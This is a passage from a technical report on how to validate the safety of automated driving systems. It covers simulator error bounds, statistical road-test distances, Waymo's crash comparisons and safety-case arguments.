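Crashes, unlike near misses, are too rare for this method. If the ADS crashes in one road scenario in 10,000, a sample of 500 has a 95 per cent chance of containing no crash. A simulator in which the ADS can never crash would also give an estimate of zero, and the formula would show perfect agreement with no uncertainty. Yet 500 scenarios without a crash are compatible with a crash probability of up to 0.6 per cent. Zhao and colleagues point out that the normal approximation fails here.

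A tolerance *ε* of two percentage points is also too large when the failure probability is one in 10,000, because it is 200 times that probability. *ε* would have to be far smaller. Estimating a road failure rate that low takes about 300,000 road scenarios, as with the cut-ins, and a team with that much road data would hardly need the simulator to estimate the rate.

A team can compare near misses instead, but some crashes, like the earlier one into an undetected lorry, happen without near misses beforehand. The definition also treats hazards missing from the simulation the same as false alarms. Zhao and colleagues would like a version that is stricter about missing hazards, since these are much more dangerous.

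### Studies that pair simulated and physical tests

Many researchers have compared simulation with reality, but fewer have compared safety outcomes. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 132 compared simulated and real results directly. Across all 235, 107 measured sensor data or perception and only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. In an early example of testing the same cases in both settings, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020) used simulation to choose cases and then ran them on a track with a real vehicle. They found simulation effective for choosing track tests, but this does not establish that it can predict a failure rate.

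*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares real driving with three substitutes. In pure software simulation, the driving system sometimes failed where it succeeded in real driving, and sometimes the reverse. Putting a real vehicle in a simulated environment reduced errors in steering and braking but not in perception. Mixed reality, in which a real vehicle perceives the real world with simulated obstacles added, matched real driving most closely. This suggests that a team should test with the real version of any component its claim depends on.

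Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use paired tests to correct for the simulator instead of requiring it to match the road. They reconstructed 138 recorded intersection events in a simulator, so each had a real and a simulated result, and ran another 781 in simulation only. Their estimate of the real average is

*F̄* − *β*(*Ḡ*ₚ − *Ḡ*ₑ),

where *F̄* is the average of the real results, *Ḡ*ₚ the simulated average for the same events, *Ḡ*ₑ the simulated average for the extra events, and *β* a factor that depends on how closely the real and simulated results vary together. If the simulator always puts other cars a metre too far away, that metre appears in both simulated averages and cancels out. If the 138 events happened to be unusually difficult, the two simulated averages differ and the formula corrects for it.

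The method reduced the variance of the estimated average distance to the nearest vehicle by 82.9 per cent. Without simulation, the researchers would have needed 807 real events for the same precision. With 75 real events on curved roads and 423 additional simulated ones, the reduction was 69.5 per cent. These gains depend on correlations above 0.9 between real and simulated results. In an experiment with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the method at first produced almost no gain.

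The real and simulated drives also used the same driving software, so the simulated car probably stayed close to its recorded path, where reconstruction works best. New software might depart further from that path. The method also assumes that the real and extra events are random samples of the same traffic, and it estimates averages, not rare failures. For the 10,000 invented scenarios above, the correlation between road and simulated failures would be at most 0.09, so even unlimited simulation would reduce the variance by less than 1 per cent. Paired tests therefore help most when the simulator reproduces individual results, not just the overall failure rate.

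### Choosing where to run each test

If a simulator is reliable only in some conditions, a team needs a way to keep other tests out of it. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, describe both the test case and each test environment with the same machine-readable template, based on the taxonomy in ISO 34503. To the usual ODD attributes they add four, each rated low, medium or high:

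- how well the environment protects people from hazards during the test
- how complex a test it can handle
- how faithfully it represents the surroundings
- how faithfully it represents the system under test

Software then compares the two descriptions entry by entry and accepts an environment only if it meets every requirement.

In their case study, a lorry reverses to a loading dock by itself while a fixed camera checks that the area behind the lorry is clear. Low sun can dazzle the camera. The CARLA simulator lets testers set the sun's position but doesn't reliably reproduce the glare in the lens. The researchers therefore wrote a rule that lowers CARLA's rating for representing the system from medium to low when the sun is at most 10 degrees above the horizon and within 10 degrees of a particular compass direction. For a test with low sun, the software rejected CARLA and accepted a scale-model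 lorry with real hardware.

The method makes these decisions consistent and easy to check, but the engineers had to know about the glare before they could write the rule. The ratings are their own judgements, and Skoglund and colleagues call the three-level scale preliminary. The comparison of numbers is also crude. It accepts any required value up to the environment's maximum, so an environment rated for temperatures up to 40°C would qualify for a test at −20°C. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't yet handle ranges with both a minimum and a maximum.

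### From one part of the ODD to another

Suppose the maker of the imaginary motorway system has compared its simulator with real driving in dry weather and found good agreement. Some of that evidence also applies to dry scenarios the maker hasn't compared. The brakes work the same way whether the car ahead has cut in or was there all along, so a braking model that is accurate in one case should be accurate in the other at similar speeds. But rain reduces grip and causes spray on the sensors, and a comparison in dry weather doesn't show whether the simulator models these effects correctly.

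The team can still use the simulator to look for faults in rain, then try to reproduce them with a real vehicle. To claim a failure rate in rain, it needs comparisons with a real vehicle in those conditions or a physical reason why the simulator's error should stay within a certain limit. UN guidelines recommend that developers justify any extrapolation beyond the validated scenarios, according to Lambertenghi and colleagues. Skoglund and colleagues suggest using a more reliable environment to repeat tests that fall near the edge of a validated range.

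Tests of one part of the system have similar limits. If a team gives its planning software perfect information about every nearby car, the team can learn how the software plans, but not what happens when the cameras misjudge a distance. Even if the weather stays the same, a simulator can lose its validation when the developer changes the vehicle, for example by fitting a new camera or releasing software that drives differently.

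### Adding simulator error to the domain-wide claim

When a team combines simulated results across scenario types, it has to allow for the simulator's error in each one. If *pᵢ* is again a type's share, *uᵢ* the upper bound on its simulated failure probability, and *bᵢ* the most by which the road probability could exceed the simulated one, then

*θ* ≤ Σ *pᵢ*(*uᵢ* + *bᵢ*).

As before, the team has to split its allowance for error among the bounds. The same sum works for conditions such as dry weather and rain. Here is an invented example, in failures per million scenarios:

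| Conditions | Share of scenarios | Simulated upper bound | Allowance for simulator error | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 95% | 5 | 3 | 7.6 |
| Rain | 5% | 5 | 45 | 2.5 |

The allowances raise the bound from 5 to 10.1 failures per million, just above the earlier claim of one in 100,000. More simulation can lower the simulated bounds but can't bring the total below the 5.1 per million that the allowances add. If the team has no basis for any limit on the error in rain, it has to allow for a failure in every wet scenario, and the bound rises to 5 per cent.

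The allowances should be added in full, because the errors may all be in the same direction. If a simulator makes the vehicle's brakes too strong, every scenario type that involves braking will look safer than it is. A second simulator helps only if it doesn't have the same error, and Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that simulators can agree with each other without matching reality.

Small allowances are hard to justify. To support the 3 per million in dry weather from paired tests alone, the team would need about a million paired scenarios, with none that passed in simulation and failed on the road. In practice, the team would also have to rely on an engineering argument about the simulator. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the real driving needed to estimate residual risk and found none that could replace it completely.

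## What driving on public roads can establish

A vehicle on a public road meets real traffic, so a failure rate measured there needs no allowance for simulator error. The traffic also determines which types of scenario occur and how often, including types that nobody thought to list, which is why ISO 21448 recommends long fleet tests for unknown hazards. But a good system fails so rarely that a test fleet can drive for years without covering enough distance to reveal much about the system's most serious failures.

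### The failure-free distance

Suppose an ADS fails at a constant average rate of *λ* per mile, and its failures are independent of each other. The number of failures in *d* miles then follows a Poisson distribution with mean *λd*, and the chance of having none is e^(−*λd*). Let *A* be the highest acceptable rate. A system that is only just unacceptable completes the distance without a failure with probability e^(−*Ad*), and a worse one has a smaller chance. The team wants this chance to be no more than *α*. Setting e^(−*Ad*) equal to *α* and solving for *d* gives the failure-free distance:

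*d* = −ln(*α*) / *A*.

For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(*α*) is about 3, the same factor as for failure-free runs within a scenario type. The fleet must therefore drive about three times the average distance between failures at the acceptable rate.

One candidate for *A* is the rate of human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study by the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), calculated it for four urban areas, leaving out motorways. Drivers there were involved in 1.49 police-reported injury crashes per million miles. They were also involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. The formula then gives these distances:

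| Confidence | −ln(*α*) | Miles without an injury crash | Miles without a fatal crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 1.0 | 0.7 million | 45 million |
| 90% | 2.3 | 1.5 million | 104 million |
| 95% | 3.0 | 2.0 million | 136 million |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.1 million | 209 million |

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent increases the required distance by about half, while switching from injuries to deaths multiplies it by 68. Betschinske and colleagues write that 99 per cent confidence requires 4.6 times the distance needed for the 67 per cent confidence used in an ISO 21448 example. The formula gives a factor of 4.2 for 67 per cent and 4.6 for 63 per cent, so either the 4.6 or the 67 is probably a misprint.

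The distances are valid only under several assumptions. The failure rate has to stay the same during and after the test, which rules out changes to the software. The routes have to contain rain, darkness and difficult junctions as often as the vehicle will meet them in use. The team also has to fix the distance in advance and notice every failure. Failures are also assumed to be independent, which is doubtful because a fault that causes one failure may cause another at the same place an hour later. Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for this in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that a run fails when the previous run failed.

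### Kalra and Paddock's billions of miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the problem widely known in 2016. They calculated that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

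That calculation assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive, allowing for deaths, to show that it was 20 per cent safer than human drivers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives their result as 4.97 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 43. The difference of 11 is barely enough to rule out chance at 95 per cent confidence, because a count of 43 typically varies by six or seven.

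A failure-free test will also often reject systems that are better than required. An ADS with one-fifth of the acceptable failure rate has a 45 per cent chance of at least one failure over the 95 per cent distance, and an ADS with half the acceptable rate has a 78 per cent chance. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian statistics lets engineers use what they know about a vehicle before testing begins. They express their belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, the prior, and update it with the test results. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief instead of a full distribution. The method then uses the prior that fits this belief and gives the least favourable conclusion.

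Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure, from design reviews and simulation, that the ADS is far safer than the limit, say a hundred times safer. The least favourable place for the other 10 per cent is just above the limit. The odds that the system is acceptable then start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence. Driving *d* miles without a death multiplies the odds by about e^(*Ad*), so the required distance is

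*d* ≈ ln(19/9) / *A* = 0.75 / *A*.

With Kalra and Paddock's death rate, this is 69 million miles instead of 275 million, the same saving that *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* reports. But the saving comes entirely from the assessor being 90 per cent sure. An assessor who is 50 per cent sure needs 270 million miles, and one who is 10 per cent sure needs about 470 million, more than the ordinary formula requires.

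The method needs many more miles if deaths occur during the test. For 43 deaths, the same paper found that it needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods. A system a hundred times safer than the limit would almost never have 43 deaths, so the original belief no longer helps. The method also still places the remaining probability just above the limit.

Betschinske and colleagues know of no standard way to turn expert knowledge or experience with an earlier vehicle into a prior. They recommend a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely and reproduces the ordinary formula exactly. Using Jeffreys' prior, a common and supposedly neutral choice that gives more weight to rates near zero, reduces the failure-free distance from 3.0/*A* to 1.9/*A* without any additional evidence.

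### Tests that can continue after a failure

Under the ordinary formula, one failure ends the test, and the team has to start a new one. A sequential test avoids this by comparing two rates as the miles accumulate: the limit *λ*₀ and a better rate *λ*₁ that the developer expects to achieve. After *k* failures in *d* miles, the record is

(*λ*₁/*λ*₀)^*k* × e^((*λ*₀ − *λ*₁)*d*)

times as likely at the better rate as at the limit. Every clean mile raises this ratio and every failure lowers it. The system passes when the ratio reaches (1 − *β*)/*α* and fails when it drops to *β*/(1 − *α*), where *β* is the tolerated chance of failing a system that achieves the better rate.

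Take the human injury-crash rate as the limit and one-fifth of it as the better rate, with *α* at 5 per cent and *β* at 10 per cent. The system passes when the ratio reaches 18:

| Injury crashes during the test | Fixed test planned for that many | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 million miles | 2.4 million miles |
| 1 | 3.2 million miles | 3.8 million miles |
| 2 | 4.2 million miles | 5.1 million miles |

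A team that uses a fixed test must choose its row before driving begins, whereas a team that uses a sequential test moves down a row after each crash. The sequential test requires about a fifth more driving, but it reduces the chance of failing a system five times better than the limit from 45 per cent to about 10 per cent.

Betschinske and colleagues are less optimistic about sequential tests. They calculate that, at 99 per cent confidence, a sequential test can be shorter than a fixed one only if the team accepts a more than 92 per cent chance of failing a good system. However, their formula lets the test end only when a failure occurs, and the trade-off is much less severe if the test can end at any time. They rightly warn that both failure rates compared in the test must be no higher than the acceptance limit. One proposal they reviewed instead compared the limit with a higher rate. That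 test takes fewer miles, but a system slightly worse than acceptable can easily pass it.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value analysis uses events that fall short of a crash. Engineers choose a measure of closeness to a crash, such as time to collision, and record its most extreme values. They then fit a curve designed for the tails of distributions and extend it to the point of contact.

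For example, suppose a fleet's time to collision falls below 2 seconds once in 1,000 miles, below 1.5 seconds once in 10,000 and below 1 second once in 100,000. Each half-second decrease makes the event ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, the time reaches zero, meaning a crash, once in 10 million miles. The team can make this estimate after perhaps a million miles. But if each further half-second decrease makes the event only five times rarer, a crash happens once in 2.5 million miles. The data contain no events below about half a second, so the team can't use them to tell which estimate is right.

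According to Betschinske and colleagues, Åsljung and colleagues applied the method to recorded everyday driving and got collision estimates consistent with traffic statistics, from far less driving than a failure-free test requires. But the estimates depended heavily on the measure of closeness, and there is no accepted rule for choosing one. The method also can't predict crashes that aren't preceded by near misses.

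### Why road testing remains

These three methods are among ten that Betschinske and colleagues reviewed. Another relies on the fact that hazardous acts often do no harm. If one unnecessary emergency stop in 20 causes a rear-end crash, a limit of one such crash per 10 million miles becomes a limit of one such stop per 500,000 miles, and the required failure-free distance shrinks by a factor of 20. The team has to know what fraction of these stops cause crashes, and for an ADS that fraction may depend on how the system drives.

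Developers can also replay old recordings through new software, which can spare them a full road test after each software change. But old recordings don't show what a new or relocated camera would have recorded. Deliberately driving difficult routes should produce failures sooner. But to correct for the choice of routes, a team would have to describe a whole route statistically, and the reviewers found no one who had done so.

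They concluded that all ten had substantial shortcomings and that no alternative could fully replace road testing. They acknowledge that the ratings behind this conclusion are their own judgement, and their worked example is emergency braking, a much simpler function than an ADS. But the negative conclusion is more convincing because Continental, which supplies driver-assistance systems and would save money by doing less test driving, took part in the research and paid for it.

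Standards committees have noticed this problem too. For higher levels of automation, the usual calculation would require distances that nobody could drive. A draft of the technical specification ISO/TS 5083 suggested about as much real-world driving for Level 3 systems as for current Level 2 systems.

### Converting scenarios into miles

A developer could add scenario tests to its road record if they could be converted into miles. Amersbach and Winner proposed such a conversion, which Betschinske and colleagues summarise. It uses an estimate of how far a vehicle drives in an average scenario, along with cautious assumptions about how often scenarios overlap and how much of ordinary driving is new.

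The scenario length, overlap and repetition rate in this example are invented. If an average scenario lasts a quarter of a mile, the 136 million miles in the table above contain 544 million consecutive scenarios, or 1.09 billion if two are usually in progress at once. The cautious assumption is that no scenario repeats an earlier one. If 99 in 100 did, about 11 million tests would contain the same variety. Those tests would not support the same claim about a failure rate, however, because the repeated encounters are needed to measure how often a failure happens.

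The conversion gives the number of scenarios to test but not which ones, so the count can replace miles only if the team also weights the results by exposure and accounts for simulator error.

Converting a failure rate per scenario to a rate per mile is simpler. A vehicle that averages 30 mph and meets 30 scenarios an hour meets one per mile, so the domain-wide claim from the first section, one failure in 100,000 scenarios, means one failure in 100,000 miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study had an injury crash about once in 670,000 miles. If every failure caused an injury crash, a system that only just met the claim would have injury crashes nearly seven times as often as those drivers.

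### Waymo's 271 million miles

One fleet has now driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's first figure. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
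|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

In the first row, Waymo had about 183 injury crashes, compared with the 1,024 predicted from the benchmark. Allowing for chance variation in Waymo's count, the reduction is between 79 and 85 per cent. In the last row, Waymo had only three crashes, compared with a predicted 58, so the true reduction could be between about 85 and 99 per cent.

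The human benchmark takes more work to calculate than the Waymo figures. The company starts with police-reported crashes and the miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because when two human drivers collide, both vehicles' miles are in the total. It then weights each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, since dense districts have more crashes. Finally, it raises the human injury rate because, by a federal estimate, 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

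This last correction affects the size of Waymo's reduction, but not whether there is one. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction 74 per cent. Some differences remain uncorrected. For example, crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data don't distinguish day from night.

The average also combines very different results by type of crash. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of its total.

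### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS instead did not adjust the police-recorded crash figures for human drivers. They read each report of an automated vehicle's crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. Their rate of running into the back of another vehicle was 91 per cent lower, and their rate of being hit from behind was 40 per cent lower.

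Both studies find that Waymo crashes less than human drivers, but they differ on how often humans crash. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area while Waymo gave most weight to the districts where it drives most. Waymo's choice is reasonable for a taxi service that works mainly in busy streets, but it makes the size of the advantage depend heavily on a model of where crashes happen, so the size is much less well supported than the existence of an advantage.

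Teoh and colleagues list other reasons for caution. Judging which crashes a person would report is subjective. About half of Waymo's cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, though it doesn't rule out an effect of occupancy. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not make a system "safe". Nobody can repeat the comparison for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish comparable mileage.

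According to Quartz (2026), analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The record therefore supports a claim about Waymo's ODD and operating areas, but gives no direct evidence about driving elsewhere.

### Deaths and new software

In 271.3 million miles, human drivers at the IIHS rate would be involved in about six fatal crashes. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths. It does not list fatal crashes separately but includes any in the "serious injury or death" row, which contains three crashes. If none of the three was fatal, the 95 per cent upper bound on Waymo's fatal crash rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, and if one was, it would be 1.7. Both are below the human rate of 2.2. A second fatal crash would raise the bound to 2.3, and the record could no longer rule out a rate as high as that of human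 drivers. This rough comparison assumes that the IIHS rate applies to all of Waymo's streets.

Waymo also pools data across software releases, because smaller samples would be less informative. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them, and that each version needs some road testing of its own. Pooling is suitable for estimating the service's effect on road safety so far, but it can hide a bad update. If 250 million miles at 0.6 injury crashes per million are followed by 20 million at 1.2, the rate has doubled, but the pooled rate rises only to 0.64.

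How quickly a fleet can check a new release depends on the claim. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would take half a week to cover the 2 million miles needed for a claim about injury crashes. It would take about eight months to cover the 136 million miles needed for a claim about fatal crashes, and the developer will probably have changed the software again by then.

Some researchers fit reliability growth models, which project how failures decline as engineers repair faults. Zhao and colleagues find these models useful for tracking progress but warn that their predictions can't be trusted in advance, especially for highly reliable software, and are sometimes badly wrong. A model that projects a smooth trend misses the effect of an update that introduces a new fault.

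### A new city

The first miles driven in a city give only a rough estimate of the crash rate. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but that figure was based on two crashes in little more than half a million miles. The true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

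Driving in other cities provides some evidence before a launch. Across its five areas, Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. The system's performance has therefore carried over fairly well from one of these cities to another. But none of them gets much snow, so this evidence supports a launch in a city with weather like Phoenix's much more than one in Minneapolis. Teoh and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations.

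### The freeway suspension

The same question arises with a new road type, and a California regulator answered it for freeways in November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Earlier that month, another Waymo car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

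Waymo pointed out that the incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but it still suspended all freeway driving, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company had already paused freeway trips in several cities in May to improve how its cars respond to construction zones, so the new incidents came after an attempted fix.

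None of this contradicts the 82 per cent reduction, which covers only surface streets because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Including freeway miles would hardly have changed it. If Waymo had added 5 million freeway miles with 3.77 injury crashes per million, the same as the human benchmark for city streets, the overall reduction would have fallen from 82 to 81 per cent.

A crash count would also have missed these incidents, since a car that drives past workers without touching anyone has not crashed. To find the weakness, Waymo or the regulator had to look at one type of scenario, construction closures on freeways, and count entering one as a failure. The department's conditions for lifting the ban similarly focus on particular scenarios. Waymo has to provide evidence that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations,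 and more miles on city streets would not meet that condition.

The failure-free formula applies to closures as well as miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry. But three cars entered the same closure, and like cars passing the same flood, they do not provide independent encounters. Waymo would therefore have to count separate closures. It would also have to restart the count after each repair.

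## Safety cases, human benchmarks and what regulators require

A developer that wants to launch a new system can't wait for hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and it may know too little about its simulator's errors to calculate a credible failure rate for the whole ODD. It can still argue that the system is safe enough, usually through a safety case, a structured argument that links safety claims to evidence. The developer starts with one top claim and divides it into smaller claims until test results or other evidence can support each one directly.

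UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists the subjects that a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. It does not set a maximum failure rate or prescribe driving tests. An assessor judges whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it, so two developers can meet the standard with very different tests.

### A short safety case

Here is a safety case for the imaginary Level 3 motorway system, with invented evidence. The top claim is that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human everywhere in its ODD.

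| Sub-claim | Evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| In dry weather, the system avoids the collisions that a competent driver would avoid | 5,000 simulated conflicts and 100 track tests, compared with a reference driver | The reference driver is good enough, and the tested conflicts represent the untested ones |
| It does the same in permitted rain | 1,000 simulated conflicts and 60 track tests under sprinklers | Sprinklers affect sensors and tyres in the same way as rain and spray from lorries |
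| It hands over or stops safely before leaving the ODD | Map checks, tests of the rain sensor, and 200 volunteers who all took over in time | Owners who have used the system for months will react like the volunteers |
| Situations missing from the catalogue are rare | No new scenario type in the last 300,000 recorded scenarios | Future traffic will resemble the recordings |
| The manufacturer will notice and correct its mistakes after launch | A monitoring plan and a way to disable the feature remotely | The manufacturer will act quickly even when that is expensive |

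The sub-claims support the top claim only if they cover the whole ODD, so their coverage also needs checking. These sub-claims don't quite cover it. The ODD allows a wet road after the rain has stopped, perhaps with a low sun reflecting off it. That counts as dry weather, but if the developer ran all its dry-weather tests on dry roads, it has no evidence for this case. A reviewer can find such gaps by asking how each sub-claim could be false, as Glasmacher and colleagues did for their scenario catalogue.

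The developer did not need to know how often it rains to write this argument, but it can't use strong evidence about dry weather to make up for weak evidence about rain. It could do so in a weighted sum where rain accounts for only 5 per cent of scenarios. Doubts about the five sub-claims also accumulate. If those doubts are independent, a reviewer who is 95 per cent sure of each sub-claim should be only 77 per cent sure that all five are true.

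Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. Even if all 200 volunteers in a trial take over in time, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent. The volunteers also know they are in a trial.

### How Waymo tests collision avoidance

The first two sub-claims compare the system with a human driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo made such a comparison before it started driverless taxi services in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests cover conflicts in which another road user does something surprising and the ADS has to brake or swerve urgently. They do not cover sensor faults or conflicts that the Waymo car starts.

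To find scenarios, the team described conflicts by the type of road user, the starting and final positions, the signs or signals, the road layout and the manoeuvres. It went through the possible combinations and removed those that were outside the ODD or couldn't lead to a conflict, such as two vehicles from opposite directions both turning right. It then checked the list against American crash databases and recordings of everyday driving to make sure no known kind of crash was missing. The recordings also supplied realistic speeds and accelerations. Finally, the team added complications such as steep hills, low sun and parked vehicles that block the view.

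Waymo already had a library of scenarios from the suburbs of Phoenix, so it looked at how the new areas differed. Its cars had encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians there, and crowds of more than 20 people were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in the suburbs. The team therefore staged new scenarios on a test track. In one, a pedestrian suddenly leaves a crowd and steps in front of the car. In another, someone jumps out of the back of a double-parked delivery lorry.

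The final library contained more than 13,000 concrete scenarios, 48 per cent of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo divided them into 35 "safety groups" by the kind of conflict and the other road user involved. One group covers vehicles that cut across the ADS's path from the side, whether turning or going straight. The team ran the software through every scenario in simulation, mostly with sensor data recorded on the track, and repeated about 70 scenarios on the track to check the simulator.

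### An ideal driver as the standard

Waymo's reference driver is a computer model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents someone who is never drunk and never looks away from the danger. No human driver manages this all the time. Its reaction times come from data on real drivers who were watching the road when a conflict began, and are shorter when the surprise develops faster. Waymo can make the standard stricter by shortening these times, and it uses a stricter version for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

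Once NIEON reacts, the computer simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever works best. A human driver has to choose one without knowing the result. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond with NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent. NIEON is therefore a more demanding standard than the average driver.

To pass, the ADS must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON in each of the 35 groups, across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of serious injury is at least 5 per cent for a collision between vehicles, 1.5 per cent for a child on foot, or 10 per cent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo's ADS met the criterion on both measures,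 although Kusano and colleagues do not report by how much.

### What the pass supports

The result is good evidence that this version of the software had no gross weakness in any of the 35 kinds of conflict. A single average over 13,000 scenarios could have hidden such a weakness. But the result is not a crash rate, and Kusano and colleagues state that the tests are not meant to estimate one and that the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur. The team also concentrated on scenarios that separate good drivers from worse ones, because a conflict that everyone avoids, or that nobody can avoid, reveals no difference between the ADS and the model.

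The missing weights also limit the comparison with NIEON. Suppose NIEON crashes in 40 of the scenarios in one group and the ADS in 30, so the ADS passes. The ADS avoids 25 of NIEON's crashes, all in rare scenarios where a car runs a red light at very high speed, but it crashes in 15 common low-speed scenarios where NIEON does not. If each common scenario occurs ten times as often on the road as each rare one, the ADS would have more crashes than NIEON in this kind of conflict.

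The standard can also shift when the ADS changes. One new release braked early and hard for crossing pedestrians, where the previous release had braked lightly and passed close by. The new release had more simulated collisions in that group than the old one. Relative to NIEON, the increase was only one collision, because the ADS's new behaviour also changed when NIEON began its evasive action. The team considered the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes. They may well be right, but the number of collisions can rise while the result against the reference driver stays steady.

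Waymo also checked whether its library was complete by reviewing 419 simulated collisions, each of which showed what could have happened if a test driver had not taken over on the road. The library did not cover 106 of them, or 25 per cent, and 46 of these involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. The team added the missing scenarios. Kusano and colleagues argue that this process converges on a representative set for the ODD. A single review can't show that, and Waymo would need later reviews in which the uncovered share is clearly smaller.

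### Which collisions a system has to avoid

Regulators have tried to express a similar standard in words. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A manufacturer and an approval authority could easily disagree about which collisions this covers, so *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) proposes a way to calculate them.

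They call a scenario foreseeable if vehicles meet such scenarios more often than a chosen threshold, *ε*, measured per hour. For each scenario type, engineers look for a range of parameter values that satisfies

Exposure × (1 − probability that the values lie inside the range) = *ε*.

Everything inside the range is foreseeable. Suppose drivers around city A cut in twice an hour and *ε* is once in 100 hours. One cut-in in 200 may then lie outside the range. With the gap distribution from the earlier sections, in which 2 per cent of gaps are spread evenly between 5 and 10 metres, the foreseeable range starts at 6.25 metres. Around city B, where drivers cut in six times an hour, it starts at 5.4 metres. A cut-in at 6 metres is therefore foreseeable around city B but not around city A.

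A collision is preventable if a skilled and attentive human would avoid it. Suppose the reference driver begins to brake after 1.2 seconds, at 7 m/s². At the speeds in the earlier example, this driver needs a gap of about 8.9 metres. Around city A, the ADS then has to avoid a collision only if the gap is at least 8.9 metres:

| Gap | Foreseeable | Preventable | Must the ADS avoid a collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
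| Under 6.25 m | No | No | No |
| 6.25 to 8.9 m | Yes | No | No |
| Over 8.9 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ADS in the earlier example needs only 7.5 metres, so it satisfies the rule. But it crashes in 1 per cent of cut-ins, or once every 50 hours around city A. Real drivers crash far less often. If a calculation with real data gave such a result, the reference driver would probably be too weak, perhaps because real drivers notice that a car is about to move over and slow down beforehand. It is therefore worth calculating how often the reference driver would crash in real traffic before using it as a standard.

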